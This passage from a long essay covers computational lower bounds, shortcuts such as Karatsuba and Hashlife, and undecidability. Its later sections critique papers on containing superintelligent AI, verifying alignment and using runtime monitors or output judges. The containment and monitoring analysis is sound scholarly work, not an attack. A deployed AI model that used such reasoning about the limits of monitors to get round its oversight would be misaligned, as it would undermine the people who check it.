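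Williams's shortcut leads to a new lower bound on time. Suppose that every question answerable with n cells of memory took at most n¹·⁸ steps. His method could then answer all of them with only about n⁰·⁹ cells. But a hierarchy theorem for memory shows that some questions answerable with n cells cannot be answered with n⁰·⁹. So some of these questions must take longer than n¹·⁸ steps, and the same argument works for any exponent below 2. One such question is whether a given program halts without using more than k cells of memory, with k written as tally marks. The strongest earlier bound of this kind, for machines with more than one tape, was on the order of n log n.

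Even the new bound is probably far too low, because known methods for such questions can take exponential time. Williams notes that for decades researchers commonly believed that a memory saving as large as his was impossible, and some had built other results on that assumption. The belief that NC and P are different could also be wrong, although there is no particular sign that it is.

### Why particular problems resist proof

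The diagonal argument works because its question is about programs, so one can derive a contradiction by giving a supposedly fast program its own text as input. Finding a wedding seating plan is not a question about programs. Proving a lower bound for it would require showing that every possible method is slow, including methods that work nothing like a search through seating plans.

The best-known problem of this sort is P versus NP. P is the class of yes/no questions that can be answered in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, whether a group of guests can sit at ten tables with no two enemies together is in NP, because one can check a finished seating plan table by table. The problem is whether every question in NP is also in P. If not, no polynomial-time method exists for the seating question, because every other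 question in NP can be translated into it.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that an ordinary diagonal argument cannot settle whether P equals NP. Such an argument would still hold if every program could look up answers from any outside source. But they found one source that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so no argument that holds for every source can prove either result. Wolfram wrote in January 2026 that the problem was still open, with almost no progress in half a century.

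Wolfram's rule 30 prize, announced in October 2019, shows how little anyone can prove even about one simple rule. He offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells below the starting cell. Problem 3 is whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. His formal version is slightly stricter, since it requires that no program finish within a fixed multiple of n steps. A program that always took exactly 5n steps would be consistent with the question as worded but would refute the formal version.

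Wolfram observed that almost all known lower bounds for explicit problems are weak and based on how much information a program must read or write. For the nth cell, such a bound would be about log n steps, the number needed to read the digits of n.

Even this tiny bound is unproven for rule 30. Nobody knows whether the column eventually repeats, which is Problem 1 of the prize. If it did, the colour of any later cell would depend only on its position in the cycle, and a program could find it with very little work. The column does not repeat in its first billion cells, and Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. She ran the rule sideways to reconstruct the pattern to the left of the two columns, a method that doesn't work with only one.

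A proof that P and NP are different would not help either. If the input is a row of n cells, running rule 30 forwards for n steps takes about n² updates, so the prediction is in P. The related NP problem is to work backwards and decide whether any starting row leads to a given later row, which may mean trying 2ⁿ candidates.

Wolfram strongly suspects that no shortcut exists. He has applied many statistical tests to the column and tried to train neural networks to predict it, without finding any regularity. These attempts cover only the methods he thought of, so they cannot establish a lower bound. In his January 2026 essay, he mentions that an earlier prize, for a proof about a small Turing machine, was won within months, but he reports no solution for rule 30.

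### Trying every small machine

Wolfram could prove lower bounds for the 4,096 Turing machines with two colours of cell and two internal states because he tried them all. He found that 2,017 of them stop on every input, and that these together compute 189 different functions. Eight of the functions need quadratic time, which here means about 2n² steps for an input of n binary digits, and each of the eight has only one machine of this size that computes it.

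Machine 378 is one of the two slowest machines that return their input unchanged. In the worst case it takes 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps on an n-digit input, because its head moves back and forth through the digits like a binary counter. For a 20-digit input, that is 4,194,301 steps. Other machines do the same job in one step, so the exponential running time comes from the program rather than the problem it solves.

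The other two-state machines with exponential running times also compute trivial functions, for which faster machines exist. So no function computed by a machine in this class requires exponential time.

That changes with three states. There are 2,985,984 such machines, and they compute about 18,000 functions. For some of these, every three-state machine takes exponential time. One is the function that machine 1342057 computes, which adds to its input a small number that depends only on the remainder after division by 16. This is hardly a difficult sum, yet no other three-state machine can do it, apart from an equivalent twin, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially. (Wolfram gives the rate as 2ⁿ in one place and 4ⁿ in another.)

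Wolfram then searched the 4,294,967,296 machines with four states and found 2,220 that compute the same function. Most are exactly as slow in the worst case, but one needs no more than 7 steps even for long inputs. The exponential lower bound therefore holds for three-state machines but not for four-state machines.

The same example weakens Wolfram's comparison with P versus NP. A nondeterministic machine can choose between several rules at each step, and its running time is measured using the choices that give the shortest successful run. Wolfram found a very small nondeterministic machine that computes this function in about 5 steps, while a three-state machine that cannot choose takes exponential time. But the four-state machine is nearly as fast and cannot choose either, so the gap is a poor small-scale example of P differing from NP.

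For other functions, larger machines were not much faster. Machine 600720 takes 315,391 steps on the input 34, and Wolfram found 1,602 four-state machines that compute the same function, none of them substantially faster. He expects that as machines get larger, there will be more and more functions that no increase in size can speed up much, and he would call these "absolutely computationally irreducible". The enumeration partly supports this expectation but cannot prove it, because there might always be a faster machine at the next size.

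Some of the counts for three-state machines are also less certain than an exhaustive search suggests. One machine stops on every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42. Wolfram's totals assume that any machine that ever fails to stop does so on some input up to 2 million, and that any machine still running after 100 million steps will never stop.

These searches are also weak because their machines have so few methods. None with up to four states can double or square a number. The bacteria count became fast through doubling and squaring, so a search that stopped at four states would have missed both shortcuts. Searching larger machines soon becomes impractical, since there are about 10 trillion with five states.

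## Expensive calculations that were shortened, and some that were not

A faster method may exist even if everyone who has worked on a problem uses a slow one. When nobody has a proof, people often argue from experience that there is no faster method, but this argument has failed for calculations far older than rule 30, including the long multiplication taught in schools.

### Three products instead of four

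The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² small products. According to Scientific American, mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that no method could be faster. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov made this a formal conjecture and mentioned it at a Moscow seminar in 1960. Within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, found a faster method.

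For two-digit numbers, the school method amounts to

(10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd,

which has four products, ac, ad, bc and bd. But the two in the middle are only needed as a sum, and

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

So three products are enough, with some extra adding and subtracting. For 43 × 26, the products are 4 × 2 = 8, 3 × 6 = 18 and (4 + 3) × (2 + 6) = 56. The middle term is 56 − 8 − 18 = 30, and the answer is 800 + 300 + 18 = 1,118.

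With long numbers, a, b, c and d are halves of the numbers instead of single digits, and the same trick applies to each of the three smaller products. Each halving therefore multiplies the number of products by three instead of four. Numbers with 1,048,576 digits can be halved 20 times before reaching single digits, so the school method takes 4²⁰ digit products, about 1.1 trillion, while Karatsuba's takes 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. That is 315 times fewer, and the ratio grows with the length of the numbers, because the school method is O(n²) and Karatsuba's is O(n¹·⁵⁸). The additions only change the constant factor.

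Kolmogorov himself presented the result for publication in Karatsuba and Ofman's *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (1962). Wikipedia's *Karatsuba algorithm* lists two faster successors, from 1963 and 1971. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced an O(n log n) method, but its constant factor is so large that it is faster only for numbers too long for anyone to store. Many researchers expect that n log n is the minimum, but nobody has proven it.

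Fast multiplication also makes at least one complicated-looking cellular automaton quicker to predict. Wolfram points out that successive powers of 3, written in base 6 one below the other, follow a cellular automaton rule exactly. Each new digit depends only on the digit above it and that digit's right-hand neighbour. Row n is 3ⁿ, so repeated squaring can compute it without computing every row in between.

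How much repeated squaring saves depends on the multiplication method. Row 1,000,000 has about 613,000 digits, and computing every row up to it takes about 300 billion cell updates. Repeated squaring would still need more than 100 billion digit products with the school method, but roughly a billion with Karatsuba's method, discovered in 1960. Before then, someone could have known about repeated squaring and still concluded that this automaton had no worthwhile shortcut.

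### Skipping the earlier digits of π

Wolfram reports a similar assumption about π. Until the 1990s, people took it for granted that nobody could compute the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it, which he published with David Bailey and Peter Borwein. Their formula adds up the following terms for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

(1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)].

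The formula produces digits in base 16, each of which stands for four binary digits. Multiplying π by 16 moves the point one place to the right, so multiplying by 16ⁿ and discarding the integer part leaves the digits that follow place n.

The formula lets one discard that part term by term, before it gets large. For n = 10, the first piece of the k = 1 term becomes 4 × 16⁹/9. Although 16⁹ is 68,719,476,736, only its remainder after division by 9 affects what comes after the point. That remainder is 1, and one can find it by repeated squaring, taking remainders along the way so that no number exceeds two digits. The same method works for much larger n and needs hardly any memory.

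The method saves little time, however. It needs about n terms to find the nth digit, so it takes at least on the order of n steps, and good methods for computing all n digits do not take vastly longer. Wolfram gives the same minimum but attributes it to working with n-digit precision, which this formula doesn't need. Plouffe refuted the claim that finding the nth digit requires computing the earlier ones. It is still not known whether some other method could find the nth digit in far fewer than n steps.

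### A shortcut that depends on the starting pattern

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid, where each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. In 1984 Bill Gosper published a method for running it, known as Hashlife.

The method relies on the fact that influence travels at most one cell per step. An 8 × 8 block of cells therefore determines its central 4 × 4 block two steps later, whatever surrounds it. A 16 × 16 block determines its central 8 × 8 block four steps later, and so on. Hashlife stores each different block once, with the future state of its centre, and computes the futures of large blocks from those of smaller ones. If the same block appears again, elsewhere in the grid or at a later time, the program looks up the result.

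The lookup tables of Natal and Al-saadi cover every possible block, so the blocks have to stay small. Hashlife stores only the blocks that occur. On a regular pattern these can become enormous, and since doubling a block's width also doubles the number of steps the program can jump, it can advance trillions of steps in seconds. On a chaotic pattern, large blocks rarely recur, so the program fills its memory with results it never uses again and may run more slowly than plain simulation.

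The Game of Life can run any program, so no method can be fast on all starting patterns. But many patterns are chaotic for a few thousand steps and then settle into still and blinking shapes, which lets the Hashlife algorithm start skipping many steps at a time. Timing Hashlife during the chaotic stretch would give a poor estimate of how long the rest of the run takes, even though the rule is the same throughout.

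### A round trip through 100 towns

Tabatabaei Ghomi's figure of 10⁶² centuries for finding the shortest round trip through 100 towns appears to come from the slowest sensible method, which is to check every possible order. The towns can be visited in 100! orders, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe checked a million orders a second, checking them all would take about 3 × 10⁶² centuries.

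People have long mistaken the time needed to try every route in the travelling salesman problem for the time needed to solve it. The mathematician Karl Menger avoided this mistake in 1930, writing only that rules needing fewer trials than the number of possible orders "are not known" (quoted in Cook, 2017, *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*). In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest tour of 33 American locations, and several people wrote to the company that the contest was impossible. Trying every tour on the fastest supercomputer of 2009, at one tour per operation, would take about 3 trillion years. (Cook's book gives 28 trillion, but his own figures work out to a tenth of that.) But in 1954, three mathematicians at the RAND Corporation had already found a tour of 49 cities by hand within a few weeks and proven that it was the shortest.

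In 1962, researchers used dynamic programming to solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of n towns, in about n² × 2ⁿ steps. Suppose the salesman has visited ten towns and is now in one of them. He could have visited the other nine in 362,880 orders. Only the shortest of these routes can be part of the best tour, because the rest of his trip doesn't depend on how he got there. For each set of visited towns and each final town, the method stores only the length of the shortest route.

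For 100 towns this still takes about 1.3 × 10³⁴ steps. A real computer doing a billion steps a second would need 400 quadrillion years. But the being that can use all those atoms could work on all the sets of one town at once, then all the sets of two, and so on. If we ignore the time it takes to move data, the being would finish in well under a second.

| Method | Work for 100 towns |
|---|---|
| Try every order | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders |
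| Skip repeats (same loop, different start or direction) | about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ routes |
| Dynamic programming | about 1.3 × 10³⁴ steps |
| Cutting planes | no good guarantee, usually seconds or less |

The last row is the RAND mathematicians' approach. It begins with an easier problem, in which the salesman may split himself and send half of himself down each of two roads. Every real tour is also allowed in this easier problem, so its best solution cannot be longer than the best tour. The solver then adds rules that all real tours obey but the current solution breaks. Each rule tends to raise the minimum length. Once the minimum reaches the length of a tour already found, that tour must be the shortest. If the solver gets stuck, it picks a road and solves two separate problems, one for the tours that use that road and one for the tours that avoid it.

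The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that one desktop computer took 0.88 seconds to find the shortest tour of 383 mountain peaks and prove that it was the shortest. Doing the same for 2,141 bars in the city of Daejeon took 66.75 seconds. In 2025 the same group found and proved the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars, for which the number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. But even dynamic programming needs only about 2 billion steps for that many, which would take two seconds at a billion steps a second.

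The problem may still be hard in general. The solvers aren't guaranteed to finish quickly, and their running time varies a good deal from map to map. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports about 44 years of processor time for the Korean bars, spread over many processors, and about 250 years for a tour of 49,687 British pubs in 2018. The group changed its strategy between the two, but it also asks whether it was just lucky with Korea. There may well be maps with far fewer stops that no known solver could handle. Whether any method is fast on all maps is the P versus NP question again.

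Gwern observes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that statements about complexity often concern specific algorithms, "which are rarely the only way to solve a real-world problem". The figure of 10⁶² centuries is correct for one algorithm, but a delivery company with 100 stops can't use it to predict how long it will have to wait for a route.

### Squaring a number 80 trillion times

No one has managed to shorten some other slow calculations, such as repeated hashing. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of digits, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. If each output of a well-designed hash function such as SHA-256 is used as the next input, nobody knows how to get the billionth output without first computing all the earlier ones.

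*Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a talk by the cryptographer Ron Rivest, is about calculations that extra processors cannot speed up. Rivest needed one in 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science turned 35 and sealed a time capsule, because he was supposed to set a puzzle that would take another 35 years to solve.

Rivest used repeated squaring, in a design he had worked out with Adi Shamir and David Wagner in 1996. The setter multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n along with a number t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after division by n, and repeats this with each new remainder, for t squarings in all. The solver then uses the final remainder to decrypt a short message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would work through the chain no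 faster than one.

With the tiny primes 23 and 47, n is 1,081. Ten squarings give

4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1048, 8, 64, 853.

The last number is the remainder of 2¹⁰²⁴, because each squaring doubles the exponent. Someone who knows the primes p and q can find it without repeated squaring. By Euler's theorem, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) places, here 22 × 46 = 1,012. So 2¹⁰²⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2¹², which is 4,096. Dividing 4,096 by 1,081 leaves 853.

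In the real puzzle, called LCS35, n has more than 600 digits and t is 79,685,186,856,218. Rivest knew the primes, so he could shrink the exponent with about 46 squarings and then finish with about 2,000 more. He estimated that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second, so he had his answer in about a second. Everyone else faced nearly 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken more than 800 years at that speed.

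Rivest got from 800 years to 35 by guessing how fast computers would improve. He assumed that they would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another 5 times faster after that, and that the solver would buy the fastest new model every year. He later thought he had been too optimistic about computers. According to The Kurzweil Library's *MIT computational puzzle still unsolved after more than a decade*, he expected the puzzle to take longer than 35 years.

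Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019, after a little over three years of computing. Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), show that the message begins "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!". A second team, led by Simon Peffers, finished on 10 May after two months.

Neither had found a shortcut. Fabrot (2019) reported that his software did all 79,685,186,856,218 squarings without error. It did more than 700,000 a second, about 250 times Rivest's figure for 1999, while Rivest's assumptions allowed for an increase of only about 20 times by the time Fabrot ran it. Much of the difference probably came from software, since Rivest based his estimate on a Java program and Fabrot used GMP, a library that specialists have tuned for arithmetic on long numbers.

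Peffers's team used chips they could rewire for this task. Desnogues (2019), in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, mentions a speed of 70 nanoseconds per squaring, which comes to about 65 days for the whole chain. The squarings have to happen one after another, but a chip can do many of the small digit products inside each squaring at the same time.

So Rivest was right about the number of steps but wrong about how many years they would take. He has since set a new puzzle that should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

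### Cheap for one predictor, expensive for another

Rivest's computer was much slower than Fabrot's, but Rivest knew the two prime factors of n and Fabrot didn't. Anyone who factored n could have used the same shortcut immediately, so a theorem about the minimum computation needed to solve the puzzle would have to state whether the solver is given the primes.

The puzzle also shows that not knowing a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. For twenty years, everyone outside the lab who wanted the answer had to run the chain, even though Rivest had already written a program that reached the same answer in about 2,000 squarings.

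Rivest built that shortcut into the puzzle by choosing the primes first. Nobody built one into rule 30, and no shortcut is known for a chain of hashes. This makes hash chains inconvenient for time capsules, because the person who sets the puzzle also has to compute the whole chain.

### Expensive to find, cheap to check

An answer that takes years to find may take little time to check. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column *A new kind of cipher* introduced the public to RSA, an encryption method that anyone able to factor a large number could break. According to the headline, this would take millions of years. Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years on a hypothetical machine that did one multiplication every nanosecond.

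The inventors of RSA encryption offered $100 to anyone who could decipher a message protected by a 129-digit number. Volunteers working over the internet factored the number in 1994. Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* puts the work at eight months on the equivalent of 750 computers, each doing ten million instructions a second. That is roughly 10¹⁷ instructions. Checking the result requires multiplying a 64-digit number by a 65-digit number, which takes 4,160 single-digit multiplications even with the school method.

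Better mathematics accounts for most of the gap between quadrillions of years and eight months. Rivest based his estimate on the factoring methods of 1977. With an elliptic-curve method from the 1980s, his imaginary machine would have had a fair chance of finding the factors in about two months.

Some answers that take a long calculation to find also take a long calculation to check. A claim to have a tour of the Korean bars that takes less than 180 days can be checked by adding up 81,998 walking times, but checking that no shorter tour exists is much harder. Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in finding good tours, had the best one the day after he received the data in December 2024, but the proof that it was the shortest took until the following March.

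A predictor who can check an answer with little computation doesn't need to trust the method that produced it. The answer could come from a guess, a stranger's program or a method that usually fails. For LCS35, a readable birthday message was good evidence that Fabrot had made no mistake, since one wrong squaring would have produced gibberish.

### When to rely on an unproven limit

These stories are a biased sample. People still tell the one about Karatsuba because he surprised everybody, but they don't tell stories about the many failed attempts to find a fast way to solve the travelling salesman problem. We therefore can't use a collection of famous breakthroughs to estimate how often such searches succeed.

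A failed search for a faster method is stronger evidence that none exists when people have searched hard. Merchants and astronomers multiplied long numbers for thousands of years, but probably few of them were trying to beat n². Karatsuba's method needs only school algebra, and he found it within a week of hearing a clear challenge. Since 1977, people have had strong incentives to find faster ways to factor, because they could win prizes, build careers or read other people's messages. They have made factoring much faster, but nobody has published a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers.

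A method that solved the travelling salesman problem quickly on every map would also give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Researchers in many fields have failed to find fast methods for equivalent problems, and each of them has in effect failed at this one too. Experts are still cautious about concluding that no fast method exists. Jack Edmonds conjectured in 1967 that there is no good algorithm, and gave as his reasons that this was "a legitimate mathematical possibility" and that he did not know. Richard Karp wrote in 1972 that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that such problems will stay intractable. Cook says there is no great theoretical reason to think that P and NP differ.

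There is less evidence about rule 30. Wolfram's prize has drawn attention to it, but the rule has no comparable family of equivalent problems, and finding a shortcut would bring no great financial reward. Wolfram accepts that regularities in the pattern could reduce the number of steps needed to find the nth centre cell below n², although he doesn't expect it to fall below n.

Cryptographers have to rely on unproven limits every day, and their practice suggests when this is reasonable. They prefer problems that many capable people have attacked for a long time. They also need the typical case to be hard, because a key picked at random has to be safe. Worst-case hardness alone is not enough. The travelling salesman problem is thought to be hard in the worst case, yet the shortest route through 2,141 bars in Daejeon was found in under two minutes.

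Cryptographers also leave a safety margin. RSA keys now commonly have more than 600 digits, so a factoring method a thousand times faster than today's would not threaten them. They also plan for the possibility that they are wrong. Two hash functions that were once standard, MD5 and SHA-1, failed in 2004 and 2017 respectively, when researchers found different files with the same hash, and software makers moved to other functions. A large quantum computer is a known threat to RSA because it could factor numbers in polynomial time.

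With these precautions, a bank can reasonably treat factoring its key as impossible this year. That assumption would be less safe if its messages had to stay secret for 35 years, since someone could record them now and wait for a better method. However long people searched for such a method without finding one, their failure wouldn't prove that none exists.

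## Undecidability is a separate claim

A yes/no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Undecidability doesn't imply that any particular case takes a lot of computing. People who argue that an AI system cannot be predicted often cite undecidability and irreducibility as if they were one result.

### One checker against all programs

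Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops on a given input, is undecidable. This means that for every program meant to decide halting, there exists a case, consisting of a program and an input, on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer. Most misreadings of his result come from changing the order of "for every" and "there exists".

For every program H that claims to decide halting, there exist a program and an input on which H answers wrongly or never answers.

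The proof uses H to construct a program on which H fails. This program, G, takes the text of a program as input and uses H to check whether that program would halt when run on its own text. G loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about that run. If H never outputs an answer, it has also failed. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick with a time limit added.

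The statement would be false with the quantifiers reversed, because there is no single program on which every checker fails. For a particular program and input, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", so a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets it right. One can also repair H by adding G as a special case, but the repaired checker is a new program, and the same construction produces a new G on which it fails.

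Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from halting to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, and any program Q meant to check for it, there is a program R on which Q answers wrongly or never answers. To build R, take a program A that has the property and a program B that lacks it. R first runs Q on R's own text, then behaves like B if Q answered "yes" and like A if Q answered "no".

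The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that one can decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them.

### What does not follow

Neither theorem implies that most programs are hard to predict. Each checker fails on some programs, but those may be rare among the programs people are likely to encounter. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple machine and tested whether they would ever carry out one forbidden operation. No method can answer that question for all programs, but running each program for a while found nearly all of those that carried out the operation. Among the 24-instruction programs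 that did so, running them for 8 steps missed 30.2%, 32 steps missed 0.2%, and 128 steps missed none.

These figures exclude the programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle, which would include the hardest cases. Random programs also differ from the ones people write. Still, he concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it is certain to arise when someone writes a program to defeat the checker but rarely does otherwise.

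Undecidability also doesn't imply that a given program is unpredictable, even if nobody can predict it today. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and carries out the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, there is no such number, but nobody has proven it. So nobody knows whether the program is safe, and running it for a million steps doesn't settle the question. But this is a single case, and a proof of the conjecture would show that the program is safe.

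Finally, nothing here makes it undecidable what a program does within N steps, since one can run it for N steps and look.

### The mouse and the trap

Steven Byrnes initially equated Rice's theorem with computational irreducibility in his 2024 blog post *The Active Self* (then titled *The Homunculus*), which is about free will and how people picture their own minds. He took the theorem to mean that the only way to be certain what most algorithms will do is to run them step by step.

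A commenter with a doctorate in programming languages objected that the theorem proves only that some program defeats the checker, so nothing follows about most programs. The commenter also doubted that running every step is the only way to find out what a program does. Optimising compilers, which translate source code into faster machine code, often remove parts of a program without running them. Rice's theorem is also not the same thing as computational irreducibility.

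Byrnes withdrew the claim but still thought it might be true. The commenter then applied the theorem to a real mouse, Crumbs, which had walked into a humane trap. Suppose we treat the mouse's brain as a program and ask whether it will output "walks into trap".

1. By Rice's theorem, every checker for this property fails on some program. That program need not be anything like Crumbs. If the program is a single instruction to print "walks into trap", the answer is obvious, and the theorem doesn't imply that Crumbs is any harder.
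2. The proof does construct a specific exception, but that program runs the checker and then does the opposite. Crumbs didn't know what checker anybody had written, and was "probably not very good at emulating Python".
3. Nobody is entitled to name Crumbs as the exception. The theorem guarantees that an exception exists, and the proof determines which program it is.
4. The theorem concerns behaviour over unlimited time, including long after the universe has died. People want to know what the mouse will do today or this year, and for a fixed number of steps the question is decidable.

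Byrnes agreed that the two ideas were "pretty different". He deleted every mention of Rice's theorem and linked to a short proof that computationally irreducible programs exist. Whether such a proof succeeds depends on the definition of irreducibility, and under Zwirn's strict definition it is still an open question whether such programs exist.

Both of them still accepted that getting the output of a complex algorithm, such as the one a brain runs, requires going through at least some of its steps. The corrected post makes a stronger claim, that the only reliable way to learn the output of the algorithm behind human decisions is to run it step by step. The commenter's example of compilers fits the weaker claim but counts against the stronger one, because it describes a method that skips half the steps and runs the rest.

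Byrnes argues that if a shortcut existed, the brain would already be using it. This is somewhat plausible, since thinking uses energy and a slow decision can be fatal. But people used the slow method of multiplication for thousands of years because nobody had found a faster one, and evolution may have missed shortcuts too. An outside predictor might also know something the brain doesn't, as Rivest knew the two primes in his puzzle. This leaves Byrnes with the weaker claim that nobody knows a shortcut, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's is relevant to that.

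### A proof about harmful programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to an AI far more intelligent than any human. In its containment strategy, a program R runs on an input D only if a function Harm(R, D) has determined that the run will not harm humans. The paper proves that no such function can exist.

1. Suppose Harm always answers correctly.
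2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if T halts on I, so it harms humans exactly when T halts.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it requires Harm to handle every possible program, always answer and never make a mistake. It also sets no deadline for the harm, so the program would count as harmful even if T ran for 10¹⁰⁰ years before the harmful routine began. If only harm within the next century matters, the question becomes whether T halts within that century, which is decidable.

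Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from all programs to one superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its inputs can include any program, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. A single machine with infinitely many possible inputs can have undecidable behaviour, but being able to simulate every program isn't enough to make it undecidable whether the machine will harm humans. An emulator can run every program in isolation without ever calling the harmful operation, and anyone can check this by reading its code. The conclusion requires a machine that would actually carry out the instruction "run T, then harm humans". Developers who knew their machine would do this would have little need to compute Harm before deciding not to switch it on.

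Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a solution to the harming problem has to simulate R. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, which confuses undecidability with irreducibility. A checker can clear a program without running it if the program contains no harmful instruction. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they called simulating a superintelligence "theoretically (and practically) infeasible". In 2021 they strengthened "infeasible" to "impossible".

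They are more careful in their glossary, where they note that the halting problem does not prevent anyone from predicting what particular programs will do. Elsewhere they accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate.

A checker can also avoid errors by sometimes giving no answer. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in his simple language, using methods that return an answer only when it is proven. These methods settled the safety question for 98.2% of the programs and were never wrong. He gives the Linux kernel's check on small add-on programs as a working example. It accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some that would have done no harm.

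Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment by comparing it with the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape among all machines of its size that eventually stop. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. At the time, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, although people believed that they never stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none of the remaining machines beats the known champion, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. This settled the five-state case, but the general problem remains undecidable.

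Others have since stretched the result. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites it as showing that, for sufficiently expressive systems, nobody can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. But the proof is about judging a whole program in advance. A monitor that blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it doesn't need to know whether the program would ever have got that far. (Recognising real harm is much more difficult than recognising one instruction, but that difficulty has nothing to do with the halting problem.)

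*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students that, by Rice's theorem, guarantees about "aligned" AI behaviour can never be total. This is true for a verifier that must handle arbitrary programs, but the theorem doesn't rule out a complete guarantee for one system, or for a family of systems designed to be easy to check.

### Systems that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing such a family by building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, and making sure that every system halts. A 2024 preprint of the argument, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accepts that no verifier works for arbitrary AI systems.

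An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for each input. Suppose we have a "judge", a program that approves or rejects any output. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and we could check the network on all of them by running it on each one and submitting every output to the judge. Melo and colleagues call this problem "decidable, though untractable".

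It takes less computation to run the judge while the system is in use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless standard reply. This guarantees that the judge approves every output, and nobody has to try all the inputs. However, the judge has to run every time, the standard replies may be useless, and somebody has to write a judge that captures what people want.

Loops can bring undecidability back. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers cap the length of its output. But an agent that keeps calling the model may still run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the whole system, such as a counter that forces it into a final state.

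Melo and colleagues go too far when they claim that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can also decide its other properties. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and misbehaves if T has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it misbehaves on some input if and only if T halts, so deciding whether such programs ever misbehave means solving the halting problem. The network above avoids this problem because it also has a finite number of inputs. Halting also doesn't make a system safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

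Gumbau Mezquita replied to them in June 2026. He accepts that one can decide whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, although the check may take an enormous amount of computation. But an AI that rewrites itself may turn into a different system, so he argues that a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration it might reach. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a logical statement is true of all finite structures.

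This objection works only if the system can grow without limit, because "all finite structures" includes structures of every size. If an AI runs on hardware with a fixed amount of memory and cannot add more, it has a finite number of possible states, even if it rewrites itself. The question is then still decidable, though answering it may take an enormous amount of computation. Pérez-Acle, who also discusses Melo and colleagues, agrees that exact answers are possible for restricted systems with inputs of fixed length.

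### Decidable and out of reach

It would be a mistake to conclude that a decidable question is one somebody can actually answer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are exactly 1,000 tokens long is

50,000¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴'⁶⁹⁹.

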